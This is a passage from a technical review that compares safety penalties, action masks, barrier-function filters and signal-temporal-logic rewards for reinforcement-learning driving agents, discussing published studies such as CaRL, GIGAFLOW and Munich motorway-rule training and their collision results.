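(The last two columns before the speeds differ only in the disturbance.)

The agent with the mask didn't collide in any condition, and in dense traffic it drove 2% more slowly than OARL. It also merged successfully on every drive in a ramp scenario it hadn't trained on. OARL's success rate there was 100% without disturbance and 99% with it, but it drove much more slowly.

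Six conditions with 500 drives each total about 19,000 kilometres. With no collisions over that distance, the true collision rate could still be as high as one per 6,000 kilometres at the 95% confidence level, far above the human rate of one per 800,000 kilometres.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. Its agent differs from OARL in other ways too, and He and colleagues didn't test their own algorithm without the mask or add the mask to one of the others. The mask is still the most likely explanation for the gap in dense traffic, where OARL's collision rate was a hundred times its rate in light traffic. However, the penalty for collisions was small. At 30 m/s, a collision subtracts 0.8 from a step that earns 0.87 for speed, so most of what the agent loses by crashing is the reward for the rest of the drive. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

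In the paper's notation, the policy receives the disturbed state and the mask receives the original one. If the software works the same way, the mask had accurate distances throughout, so the results with disturbed observations don't show how well it works with faulty sensors. A test with a small real vehicle doesn't show this either, because it took place in an 8 by 8 metre room with no obstacles.

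### What a filter can guarantee

In their paper's title, He and colleagues promise safety guarantees, but they leave theoretical guarantees to future research. A filter can guarantee safety only if a safe action always exists, the filter always finds it, and the model behind the filter is correct.

A *control barrier function* makes these conditions explicit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use one at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Their function $h$ is the squared distance to another vehicle minus the square of the required distance, so it is positive when the agent is far enough away. In its simplest form, the filter looks for the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies

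$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_k, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, a value of 100 can fall to 90 in the next step and 81 in the one after, but never below zero. Li and colleagues use a more complex version because acceleration affects the distance only through the speed.

The proof holds only if the filter predicts the next state correctly. This filter's predictions are based on other vehicles keeping their current velocity, which is often wrong at an intersection, so a trained network corrects part of the error. The filter also relaxes the constraint when the policy's estimated uncertainty is below a threshold, and about 95% of the values that Li and colleagues used to set that threshold fall below it. If $h$ is already zero, even a small relaxation allows it to become negative. A buffer in the required distance can offset some of this, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

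In their tests, violations include collisions and breaches of traffic rules, and a drive counts as frozen if the agent runs out of time:

| Method | Protection | Violations | Frozen | Violations, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None beyond the reward | 21.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% |
| Lagrangian | Cost with a limit | 12.4% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| QPSL | Filter with a linear model of danger | 22.5% | 0.2% | 36.1% |
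| Recovery RL | Backup policy when risk is high | 15.0% | 42.0% | 15.8% |
| RUDC-T | Barrier filter and risk-averse learning | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

RUDC-T, one of two variants that Li and colleagues propose, performed best, but it still broke a rule or crashed on about one drive in 22, and on one in 13 in the harder task. QPSL did no better than SAC, which has no filter, although the difference between them is well within the spread between runs. So a filter based on an inaccurate model may give no protection. RUDC-T also learns to avoid the worst outcomes, so its advantage doesn't come only from the filter.

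### Removing the filter

Suppose an agent is too close to the car ahead and the mask has removed acceleration from its available actions. Without the mask, one policy would accelerate with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1, and another would do the reverse. With the mask, both always brake and receive the same reward, so the rewards give the agent no reason to prefer the second policy.

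The algorithm that He and colleagues use could make this worse. It updates the policy using the unmasked probabilities and an estimate of each action's return. The agent never accelerates in these states, so it gets no experience that would correct the estimate for accelerating. If that estimate is too high, training can raise the unmasked probability of accelerating there. The estimate could equally be too low, and their tests don't show which, because they always kept the mask on.

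An agent trained with a separate cost carries out the actions it chooses, so any caution it learns is part of its policy. The Lagrangian agent in the intersection tests had about 40% fewer violations than SAC without any filter on its actions. It also froze almost four times as often, so some of its caution was a failure to cross the intersection.

A designer can combine the two approaches by giving the agent a cost of 1 whenever it chooses an action that the filter has to block. The policy that prefers to accelerate then incurs an average cost of 0.9 per step, and the other policy incurs 0.1. With a mask, the agent has to choose from its original probabilities before the mask is applied. The cost gives the agent an incentive to choose safe actions itself, while the filter still blocks the remaining unsafe ones. The designer can check how much the policy has learned by switching the filter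 off in simulation and counting the crashes.

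## Traffic rules in temporal logic, scored by how far they are met

A cost or penalty based on the RSS safe distance is computed one moment at a time, but the RSS proper response is a sequence in which the car delays for at most the response time and then brakes until the gap is safe. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for rules of this kind, which describe how measured quantities such as gaps and speeds may change over time. Each rule also gives every drive a *robustness value*, which is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. A designer can use this value as a reward.

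### Two rules and their values

The smallest part of an STL rule is a comparison, such as "the gap minus the safe distance is at least zero". Longer rules join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and extend them over time with "always", "eventually" and "until". With $\Box$ for "always", the rule "always keep the safe distance" is

$$\Box\,\big(g_t - d_{\min}(t) \ge 0\big)$$

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, give the traditional definitions of the robustness value:

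| Part of a rule | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Comparison $f \ge 0$ | $f$ itself |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A over the period |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A over the period |

"A or B" takes the larger of the two values.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a truck that holds 15 m/s, with the RSS settings that gave a safe distance of 42 metres at 30 m/s. The gap becomes unsafe at 0.5 seconds, and after the response time the car brakes at 7 m/s²:

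| Time | Speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 36.0 m | 34.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 20 m/s | 33.5 m | 34.8 m | −1.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 20 m/s | 31.0 m | 34.8 m | −3.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 16.5 m/s | 29.4 m | 21.6 m | 7.8 m |
| 2.0 s | 13 m/s | 29.5 m | 10.3 m | 19.2 m |

The value of "always keep the safe distance" is the smallest margin, −3.8 metres, so the car broke the rule by 3.8 metres. The value of "eventually reach a safe distance" is the largest margin, 19.2 metres. If the rule also includes a speed limit of 22 m/s, the value at the last step is the smaller of 19.2 metres and 9 m/s. Metres and metres per second aren't comparable, so the designer has to decide how to scale them.

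The second rule, "if the situation becomes dangerous, brake properly until it is safe", needs a *release* operator, written $\mathcal{R}$. The condition on its right must hold until the condition on its left becomes true. From the moment the danger begins, the braking part of the rule is

$$(g_t \ge d_{\min}(t))\;\; \mathcal{R}_{[\rho,\infty)}\;\; (a_t \le -a_{\text{min,brake}})$$

At every step after the response time, either the gap is safe again or the car is braking at 6 m/s² or harder. At 1.0 seconds the car brakes 1 m/s² harder than it has to, which gives a value of 1. At the later steps the gap is safe, and the values are 7.8 and 19.2. The smallest value is 1, so the car satisfied this rule even though it broke the first one.

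The value is less informative for a car that never brakes. Its braking falls 6 m/s² short, but its robustness value is only −1.3. This is the best margin since the danger began, and the "or" takes it because it is larger than −6. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² also gets −1.3. The value rises only when braking exceeds about 4.7 m/s², so an agent trained on it would get no credit for its first attempts at braking.

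### The published encoding of RSS

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, showed that STL can express RSS. They encoded the rules for keeping a safe distance ahead and to the side, and wrote that the other rules could be encoded similarly. They also adjusted the release operator so that the duty to brake ends at the step when the gap becomes safe.

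Hekmatnejad and colleagues then checked recorded traffic from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios, against these rules. The checks ran efficiently even in heavy traffic, and human drivers seldom broke the rules. However, the checks assumed fast reactions. Assuming slower reactions lengthens the safe distance, so many of the same drives could count as violations.

This work tested drives rather than training an agent, and later encodings also focused mainly on testing. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) applies the RSS limits only to the car under test and leaves the other vehicles as free as possible. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to define danger in a standard set of critical scenarios, which leaves few parameters to tune.

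### Why the value is awkward as a reward

The simplest reward is the robustness value of the whole drive, given at the end. The car in the trace would receive −3.8 on its last step. This reward distinguishes a small violation from a large one, but it comes as late as a crash-only penalty.

To give feedback earlier, the designer can make each step's reward the change in the smallest margin so far. Before discounting, the car receives 1.2, −2.5, −2.5, 0 and 0, which add up to −3.8. But the agent now needs to keep track of its worst margin. When the margin falls to −3, the car loses points only if that is a new low, so a car that was at −3.8 earlier loses nothing. The braking rule has the same difficulty, because the agent's duty depends on how long ago the danger began. In both cases, the current gap and speeds don't fully determine the reward, so they aren't enough to serve as the state of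 a Markov decision process.

Keeping only the worst moment also hides improvements. The car in the trace raises its margin from −3.8 to 19.2 and gets no reward for it, although it avoids a further loss. Varnai and Dimarogonas call the equivalent problem with rules joined by "and" the *shadowing problem*. If two rules each have a value of −1 and the agent improves one to −0.5, the combined value is still −1.

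They replaced the minimum with an average weighted towards the worst value. With their settings, the combined value in this example rises to −0.93. If the value of the better-met rule rises further, to 1, the combined value falls back to almost −1, so the agent loses reward for doing better. They proved that any "and" with all the properties they wanted, including a correct sign and credit for partial progress, must have this kind of reversal.

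In their test, a simulated robot had to keep visiting two regions. When learning succeeded, the new value led to a satisfactory policy 20–25% sooner than the traditional one. Without guidance towards the solution, however, only 60% of 25 runs with the new value found a feasible policy, compared with 84% with the traditional one.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) gives the agent a compact memory instead of its full history. A program translates the rule into a *reward machine*, a set of modes with conditions for moving between them. For the braking rule, the modes could be "safe", "must soon brake" and "failed". Whenever a new deadline begins, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list, and the agent receives this list along with its usual observations.

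The entries share a total weight of 1, and the reward at each step is proportional to the weight in acceptable modes. An agent that meets one deadline can therefore earn some reward even while it misses another, which reduces the shadowing problem. Near the boundary of a condition, the machine splits the weight between success and failure, so a wider margin earns more reward. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with a return of 1, the highest possible, satisfies the rule with probability 1.

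They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand, with five random seeds. The agent had to reach one region and then another without leaving a safe interval. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents trained on robustness values. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the relevant signal, and others used a network with a learned memory.

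On the easier version, agents with reward machines soon satisfied the rule on every run and beat the others on all tasks but one. On the harder version, the other agents did much worse, while those with reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. This is good evidence that explicit clocks help with deadlines, but none of the tasks involved driving. The list held at most 50 entries, and the machine treated anything beyond that as a failure. This limit could matter on a busy road, where each nearby vehicle could start its own clocks.

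### Tube rewards

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, deal with time before training begins. A program first computes a *spatiotemporal tube*, a region that moves and changes size so that any path inside it satisfies the rule. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward is

$$r_t = k\,\big(R(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert\big)$$

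where $x_t$ is the agent's state and $k$ a scaling factor. With $k = 1$ and a radius of 2 metres, the agent earns 1.5 at half a metre from the centre and −1 at 3 metres. It needs no record of the past, only the current time as an extra input.

Every movement towards the centre increases the reward. However, a box-shaped version adds up a separate margin for each dimension, so a large margin in one dimension can offset a violation in another. For example, with equal weights, an agent that is 1 metre outside the tube sideways and 2 metres inside it lengthwise still gets a positive reward.

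The method worked on a wheeled robot avoiding fixed obstacles, a pole on a cart, and a spacecraft. For the robot, computing the tube took about a minute and training took about an hour. The cart briefly left its tube, and Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting.

They also didn't test road driving, where the tube would be harder to compute. The obstacles in the robot's task don't move, but the safe region behind a truck depends on when its driver brakes. A planner would have to predict the braking or keep recalculating the tube.

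### Learning German motorway rules

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich did train driving agents on temporal-logic rules. In *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff used three rules for German motorways, based on earlier work by Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*:

- **Safe distance:** keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, unless it has recently cut in.
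- **Braking:** brake harder than 2 m/s² only if the gap ahead is unsafe, or if a vehicle is ahead and the agent isn't braking at least 2 m/s² harder than it.
- **Speed:** keep to the limits for the lane and vehicle type, and to speeds that suit visibility and braking.

Unlike a plain distance penalty, the first rule depends on earlier events. Gressenbuch and Althoff set the exemption after a cut-in at 3 seconds. This avoids penalising the agent for another driver's manoeuvre, but it also removes the penalty for failing to respond. In the earlier cut-in example, the agent that held its speed would not have broken the distance rule during those 3 seconds.

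Gressenbuch and Althoff define the robustness value of this safe-distance condition as the gap minus the safe distance, and use such values to predict other drivers' violations. Wang and colleagues instead train with a cost that is 1 at every step that breaks any of the three rules and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 20 for a collision or for leaving the road, and small rewards for progress. The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier to hold the discounted cost below 7.5, and damps the oscillations as Stooke and colleagues proposed. The limit applies to an estimate of the average cost over the worst outcomes, rather than over all outcomes. The estimate is the mean plus 0.8 standard deviations for the cautious setting ($\alpha = 0.5$) and plus 0.2 for the milder one ($\alpha = 0.9$). The algorithm did not converge with a limit of zero.

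The training data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Wang and colleagues cut 16.5 hours of traffic into 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds and replaced one vehicle in each with the agent. They kept 30% of the scenarios for testing. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they didn't react to the agent.

The comparison included an agent without the cost, the recorded human drivers, and WCSAC, an existing algorithm that also limits bad outcomes. The researchers trained each kind of agent with two random seeds.

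| Driver | Safe distance | Braking | Speed | All rules | Collisions | Off-road | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 14% | 0% | 28% | 0% | not given | not given | not given |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 96% | 94% | 100% | 91% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 81.0% |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 96% | 94% | 99% | 91% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| Munich, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 95% | 95% | 97% | 89% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 91.3% |
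| Munich, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 94% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 91.2% |
| Recorded humans | 90% | 99% | 65% | 42% | – | – | – |

The agents learned to follow the rules because of the cost. Without it, none of the drives complied with all three rules, while about nine in ten did with it. Compliance fell by only 3% when the researchers added errors of up to 25% to the observations. The Munich algorithm and WCSAC complied about equally, but the Munich algorithm was better at staying on the road and reaching the goal.

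The agents also complied more often than the humans, but mostly because the humans exceeded the speed limits. The difference in safe-distance compliance was only 4 to 6 percentage points. The humans' overall compliance figure of 42% can't be right if their other three figures are, because overall compliance would be 54% even if no two violations overlapped.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agent trained without the cost crashed. Its reward penalised collisions only when they happened, so comparing its collision rate with those of the constrained agents would show whether obeying the rules prevented crashes. The best constrained agent still crashed on 1.8% of drives lasting at most 40 seconds, or about once every 37 minutes of driving. Some of those crashes may have happened because the recorded vehicles couldn't brake for the agent.

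### Compared with a hand-built risk field

A temporal-logic rule is easier to inspect than the risk field that Abouelazm and colleagues built from gaps and exponents. An engineer can read the rule's condition for braking and find the step at which the car violated it, but can't trace a risk-field penalty of 0.25 to any particular rule.

A readable rule still doesn't determine how to score violations. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving objectives, most of them in STL, and show that the choice of score can change which drive ranks higher. Suppose one drive comes 1 metre too close for a single step, and another comes 0.2 metres too close for ten steps. The second drive ranks higher if the score uses only the worst moment, but the first ranks higher if the score adds up the violations over all steps. For leaving the road, they had to add a distance term,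 because the area of the car outside the road stops growing once the whole car is off it.

Unlike a risk field based on current positions and speeds, temporal logic can express rules that depend on order and time, such as the exemption after a cut-in. In practice, it covers only the rules the designer has written down. The three Munich rules don't cover sideways clearance or crossing traffic, both of which the risk field handles.

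The risk field is simpler to learn from because it gives a graded penalty at every step, needs no clocks, and keeps all its terms between 0 and 1. The Munich agents learned without a graded signal, but they drove on motorways and were penalized at every step of a violation. The two groups used different roads, speeds and algorithms, so their collision rates don't show which kind of signal leads to safer driving.

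## Experiments that compare earlier penalties with simpler rewards

RSS is one of several ways to penalise danger before a crash. Other researchers have compared agents with and without penalties for leaving the track, small gaps or a short time to collision (TTC). In some experiments, the agents with the earlier penalty failed less often. In others, simpler signals did as well or better, although one prominent reward described as simple includes a TTC penalty.

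### Penalties for the track edge and for small gaps

The largest improvement comes from a racing game. In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained agents in CarRacing, where a car seen from above follows a track with obstacles. Their default reward subtracted 1 for each risky step, and their reshaped reward subtracted 200. They then tested each agent on 1,000 drives and counted how often it left the track or came close to the edge.

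| Algorithm | Off track, default | Off track, reshaped | Near edge, default | Near edge, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 721 | 5 | 5,323 | 3,177 |
| DDPG | 771 | 769 | 3,172 | 3,156 |
| DQN | 0 | 0 | 47 | 42 |

With the reshaped reward, the PPO agent almost stopped leaving the track, even though it drove more than twice as long in total. The same change barely helped DDPG, which trains one network to estimate returns and another to choose actions. DQN had the best counts, but under the reshaped reward it took no action on any test step.

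Along with the penalty change, Wu and colleagues raised the bonus for reaching new parts of the track from 1 to 1.4 and the maximum length of a training drive from 700 to 1,200 steps. They argue that agents trained on short drives tend to cut diagonally across the track because they never experience what happens next. If so, longer drives alone could explain part of PPO's improvement.

It's also unclear how early the penalty applies, because Wu and colleagues describe it once as a penalty for leaving the track and once as one for getting close to the edge. A training drive ends when its total reward falls to −400, so two steps (0.04 seconds) with a penalty of 200 are enough to end a drive that starts from zero, which makes the penalty closer to a crash penalty than to a warning. The results don't include collisions with the obstacles, so they don't show whether the agent crashed less.

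Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, did count collisions. Their agents turned left, turned right or drove straight on at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Every agent lost 50 points for a collision and gained 100 for arriving. Two baselines, one trained with PPO and one with SAC, also had a distance penalty:

$$P(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d > 0.5 \\ 1-d & 0.2 < d \le 0.5 \\ 3(1-d) & d \le 0.2 \end{cases}$$

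where $d$ is the gap to the nearest vehicle, in metres. They trained each agent with five random seeds and tested it on 500 drives per manoeuvre.

| Agent | Addition to the crash penalty | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 15.9% |
| SAC-RS | Distance penalty | 13.7% |
| SAC-Lag | Cost with a limit | 12.6% |
| RSAC | Cost with a limit, and correction of risky actions | 7.6% |
| ASAC | Attention network | 4.3% |
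| ARSAC | Attention network, cost and correction | 1.6% |
| PPO-RS | Distance penalty | 20.9% |
| CPO | Cost with a limit | 25.9% |

(For SAC, Leng and colleagues print an average of 15.2%, but their figures for the three manoeuvres average 15.9%.)

The distance penalty lowered SAC's collision rate by about 2 percentage points, less than the spread of 4 to 5 points between runs. There is no PPO agent without the penalty to compare against, so PPO's 20.9% collision rate doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

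However, the experiment is weak evidence against early penalties in general, because a penalty that starts at half a metre comes barely earlier than a crash. The agents had a target speed of 9 m/s and made five decisions a second during training, so a car could travel 1.8 metres between decisions and go from no penalty to a collision in a single step. At that speed, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is 14 metres with the RSS settings from the earlier car-following example.

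Leng and colleagues designed a cost that accounts for events further ahead. To compute it, they predict the paths of all vehicles, enlarge the vehicles' outlines by 20 to 50%, and add a penalty for each predicted overlap. RSAC and ARSAC also use this cost to correct actions. If the predicted cost of the chosen action exceeds the limit, the algorithm adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the cost is acceptable. This correction is a form of action filter, and it may explain why RSAC crashed less often than SAC-Lag.

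The attention network, which learns how much weight to give each nearby vehicle, made a larger difference than any penalty. Adding it to SAC without any risk signal removed nearly three quarters of the collisions. An agent can't avoid a danger it doesn't recognise, however early the penalty arrives. With the attention network in place, the cost and correction still lowered the collision rate from 4.3% to 1.6%, a difference well outside the spread between runs.

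The other reward terms may have contributed to the problem in the left turn. Leng and colleagues suggest that the weaker agents drove fast because each additional step added negative reward. SAC averaged 12.3 m/s in that task, compared with 8.5 m/s for ARSAC. As in the blocked lane, a time penalty can encourage an agent to rush, and a small distance penalty does little to offset this.

### Denser costs that learned faster and finished worse

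The clearest report against early penalties is in an appendix to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. In that paper, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) present COX-Q, an algorithm for learning under a cost limit. They tested it in the SMARTS driving simulator on three tasks: overtaking on a two-lane highway, crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and turning at a T-junction without traffic lights.

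The agent earns one point per metre travelled and 30 points for reaching the goal. It incurs a cost of 10 if it collides, leaves the road, drives on the wrong side or leaves its route. All of these except leaving the route also end the drive. Coming close to another car incurs no cost.

Li and colleagues report problems with several alternatives they tried. When they let drives continue after a failure, the agent's early experience filled with useless data, such as a car sitting beside the road for a long time. When they penalized leaving the road less than colliding, the agent drove off the road instead of learning to avoid the other car. When they used time-to-collision (TTC) or a risk field as the cost, the agent learned faster at first but ended up worse than with the plain cost.

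Their possible explanation is that each measure covers only certain kinds of danger, so it biases what the agent learns to treat as safe and may limit what the agent explores. For example, a TTC penalty could discourage a brisk but safe pass behind a crossing car, because the two cars are briefly on a collision course. A penalty on outcomes lets the agent find its own way to avoid them.

Li and colleagues report this from experience and give no figures for the comparison. They don't specify the formulas or say whether "worse" means more crashes, less progress or both. They trained each agent in their main driving experiments only once because training took so long, so even a measured difference might have been due to luck.

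The cost limit could also explain this result. The limit was 0.01 per drive, which at a cost of 10 per failure allows one failure in a thousand drives. If a TTC cost added 1 for every step with a short TTC, the same limit would allow one such step in a hundred drives, which is close to a ban on driving near other cars. As with repeated cut-ins under an RSS cost, the agent would give up more and more progress. Li and colleagues don't state whether they changed the limit when they changed the cost.

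Even the plain cost exceeded the limit in every published test. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and left the road twice in 2,000 drives, for an average cost of 0.07. In the overtaking test, it had 99 collisions, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to other cars changing lanes instantly and without signalling.

In the same paper's navigation tasks with small robots, the algorithms underestimated the cost early in training and exceeded the limit as a result. Li and colleagues call this underestimation the major bottleneck when costs are sparse. A denser cost should make estimation easier, which fits the faster early learning they saw in the driving tasks.

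### A "simple" reward with a TTC penalty

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for simple rewards. Many driving rewards compare the agent's speed, position and heading with targets from hand-written rules. The paper argues that such targets keep the agent from driving better than the rules and create shortcuts to reward. For example, an agent trained on the reward of Roach, a widely used driving agent for CARLA, sometimes learned to wait at green lights because standing still at the next red light would earn it the full speed reward.

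Their own reward pays only for progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100. A collision, a red-light violation or another major failure ends the drive. $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 otherwise. The factors $p_{i,t}$ reduce the payment for progress in less serious cases:

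| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | Falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over |
| Short TTC | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable driving | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car exceeds more of six limits |

CaRL penalizes predicted collisions as well as actual crashes. At each step, it predicts where every road user will be over the next second, assuming each keeps a constant speed. If the agent's predicted outline overlaps another road user's, CaRL halves the agent's reward for progress for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds in CARLA.

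That penalty is substantial. On a 1-kilometre training route, a car driving at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h earns 0.0456 points a step. With the published discount factor of 0.99, and far from the end of the route, a collision costs

$$1 + \frac{0.0456}{1-0.99} \approx 5.6$$

points, most of it lost future progress. A TTC violation costs

$$0.5 \times 0.0456 \times \frac{1-0.99^{500}}{1-0.99} \approx 2.3$$

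points, or about 40% as much as the collision. But a second violation soon after the first costs little, since the reward is already halved.

The one-second check resembles RSS only at low speeds. At 16.4 km/h, it detects a stationary obstacle up to 4.6 metres ahead, close to the RSS safe distance of 5.7 metres with the same settings as before. At 72 km/h, it detects one up to 20 metres ahead, but the safe distance is 49 metres.

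The reward avoids the blocked-lane problem because waiting carries no penalty, while a crash loses the agent 1 point and any progress still to come. However, it fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to published rewards, because a car that drives perfectly and crashes halfway earns about 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small to avoid discouraging an untrained agent from driving at all. Their results suggest that a reward can fail this test and still train a fairly capable driver, because an agent that can finish the route earns twice as much as one that crashes halfway.

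### What CaRL's scores show

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with Roach's in CARLA, using PPO and five random seeds. The *driving score*, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. A *mini-batch* is the set of samples that the algorithm averages over for one update.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
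|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The denser reward was better with small mini-batches but nearly useless with large ones. With large mini-batches, the agent learned to stand still on many routes because it could collect the position and heading rewards without driving. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more samples removes the noise that would otherwise help the agent escape this behavior.

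Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel. Training on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, with mini-batches of 16,384, raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. The longer run took a week on eight GPUs. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a planner built from hand-written rules scored 73.

This is good evidence that a reward for progress can scale better than a reward for matching target speeds and positions. It isn't evidence against early safety penalties, because CaRL has one, the TTC factor. Jaeger and colleagues didn't train a version without it, so its effect is unknown.

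Jaeger and colleagues changed how TTC enters the reward in a second version for the nuPlan simulator, which uses 15-second recorded traffic scenes. The nuPlan score gives TTC a weight of 5/16. To match this score, they turned the factors for TTC, speed and comfort into separate terms added to progress. They also doubled the training to a billion samples.

| nuPlan score, recorded traffic | Original CaRL | With added terms |
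|---|---|---|
| Overall | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| No at-fault collisions | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| TTC | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Comfort | 89.1 | 97.1 |

The overall score rose, and comfort contributed most to the increase. TTC improved slightly, but the collision score did not, and it was also unchanged, at 97.1, in traffic that reacts to the agent. An agent can therefore improve its TTC without crashing less. However, both versions were penalised for short TTC, so the experiment compares two ways of including TTC in the reward.

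In preliminary CARLA runs, the added terms made driving worse. A stationary car gets the full reward for time to collision, speed and comfort, so the agent could again earn reward by not driving. The recorded scenes in nuPlan mostly prevent this because the car starts at the human driver's speed. Multiplying the progress reward by a factor prevents it everywhere, because a car that makes no progress earns no reward.

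### Self-play and the number of crashes

In *self-play*, copies of the same policy drive many or all of the vehicles, so the traffic improves as the agent does. GIGAFLOW, Apple's self-play system from 2025, is the largest example. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that it trained for 1.6 billion kilometres in ten days. Jaeger and colleagues report that it needed a trillion samples and scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, compared with 93.1 for their tuned agent after a billion samples. The two needed similar computing power because GIGAFLOW simulates much faster. *TerraZero* (2026) calls GIGAFLOW the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, but notes that it trained only on synthetic maps and with vehicles that all handle alike.

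GIGAFLOW draws the weights of its reward terms at random and gives them to the policy as an input, so one network learns many driving styles. The designer picks the weights after training. Jaeger and colleagues' description doesn't list the terms or make clear whether TTC is among them, so the score can't count as a success for crash-only penalties.

Making the weight of an RSS penalty an input to the agent could make such penalties easier to study, because a designer could vary the weight in a single trained agent and see how collisions and speed change. Sisask and colleagues used the same kind of input and confirmed that it produced the intended range of driving behaviour. Their agents performed worse than GIGAFLOW on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks, partly because the agents exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

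*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* more directly compares two PPO agents, both trained through self-play for up to 100 billion steps. One had a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The other's reward had additional terms, such as comfort and lane alignment. Both agents had low at-fault collision rates among vehicles driven by policies like their own, but not among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

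With the simple reward, an agent can learn to avoid crashes without an early safety penalty, at least in familiar traffic. But the agent learned what was safe around the drivers it trained with. An RSS penalty might help with unfamiliar drivers, because it doesn't depend on how hard the cars in training brake. The extra terms in the complex reward were different from an RSS penalty, so their failure doesn't rule this out.

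Even when crashes are rare, a crash-only penalty could give a very good agent some information over the distance driven in GIGAFLOW, but not over the much shorter distance in CaRL. At the human crash rate, GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion kilometres would contain about 2,000 police-reported crashes. CaRL's 300 million steps in CARLA come to roughly 137,000 kilometres at its average test speed, which would most likely contain none at the same rate.

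### Why the results might differ

The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Simple signals can also win in short runs. In the SMARTS tests, the plain cost came out ahead after only about half a million steps, a tiny fraction of CaRL's training. In CARLA, the mini-batch size, not the length of training, reversed the ranking of the two rewards.

The number of failures the agent sees may matter more. After the first few thousand training steps, COX-Q collided or left the road between 1,100 and 1,800 times per task, so it had plenty of examples from which to learn the consequences of a crash. The theoretical case for early penalties concerns agents that almost never crash, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of a risk penalty in such an agent. The results are therefore compatible with early penalties being valuable for agents that rarely crash, even if they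 are unnecessary for agents that crash often.

The learning algorithm matters, since PPO and DDPG responded very differently to the same change in the racing game. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that PPO works well with their reward because PPO adds up rewards over many steps. They expect that algorithms such as SAC, which learn from one step to the next, might work less well with it, but they didn't test this. COX-Q builds on SAC and learned from a plain cost, although its progress reward still gave it feedback at every step.

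The risk measures also differ too much to support a general conclusion. The penalty that barely helped SAC applies only within half a metre of another car. TTC doesn't count a tailgater who isn't closing the gap as a risk. The risk term in the RSS intersection experiment covered more kinds of danger than either, and collisions fell. If Li and colleagues' explanation is right, a broader measure should do less harm. Training COX-Q with an RSS cost and a limit suited to it would test this.

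TTC remains common in training signals despite the doubts. Teng et al. and Abouelazm et al. both trained agents with it in 2026, but neither group removed it to measure its effect. Another reason to use TTC is that training on it can raise an agent's nuPlan score, even if the agent crashes just as often.

### Fading the penalty out

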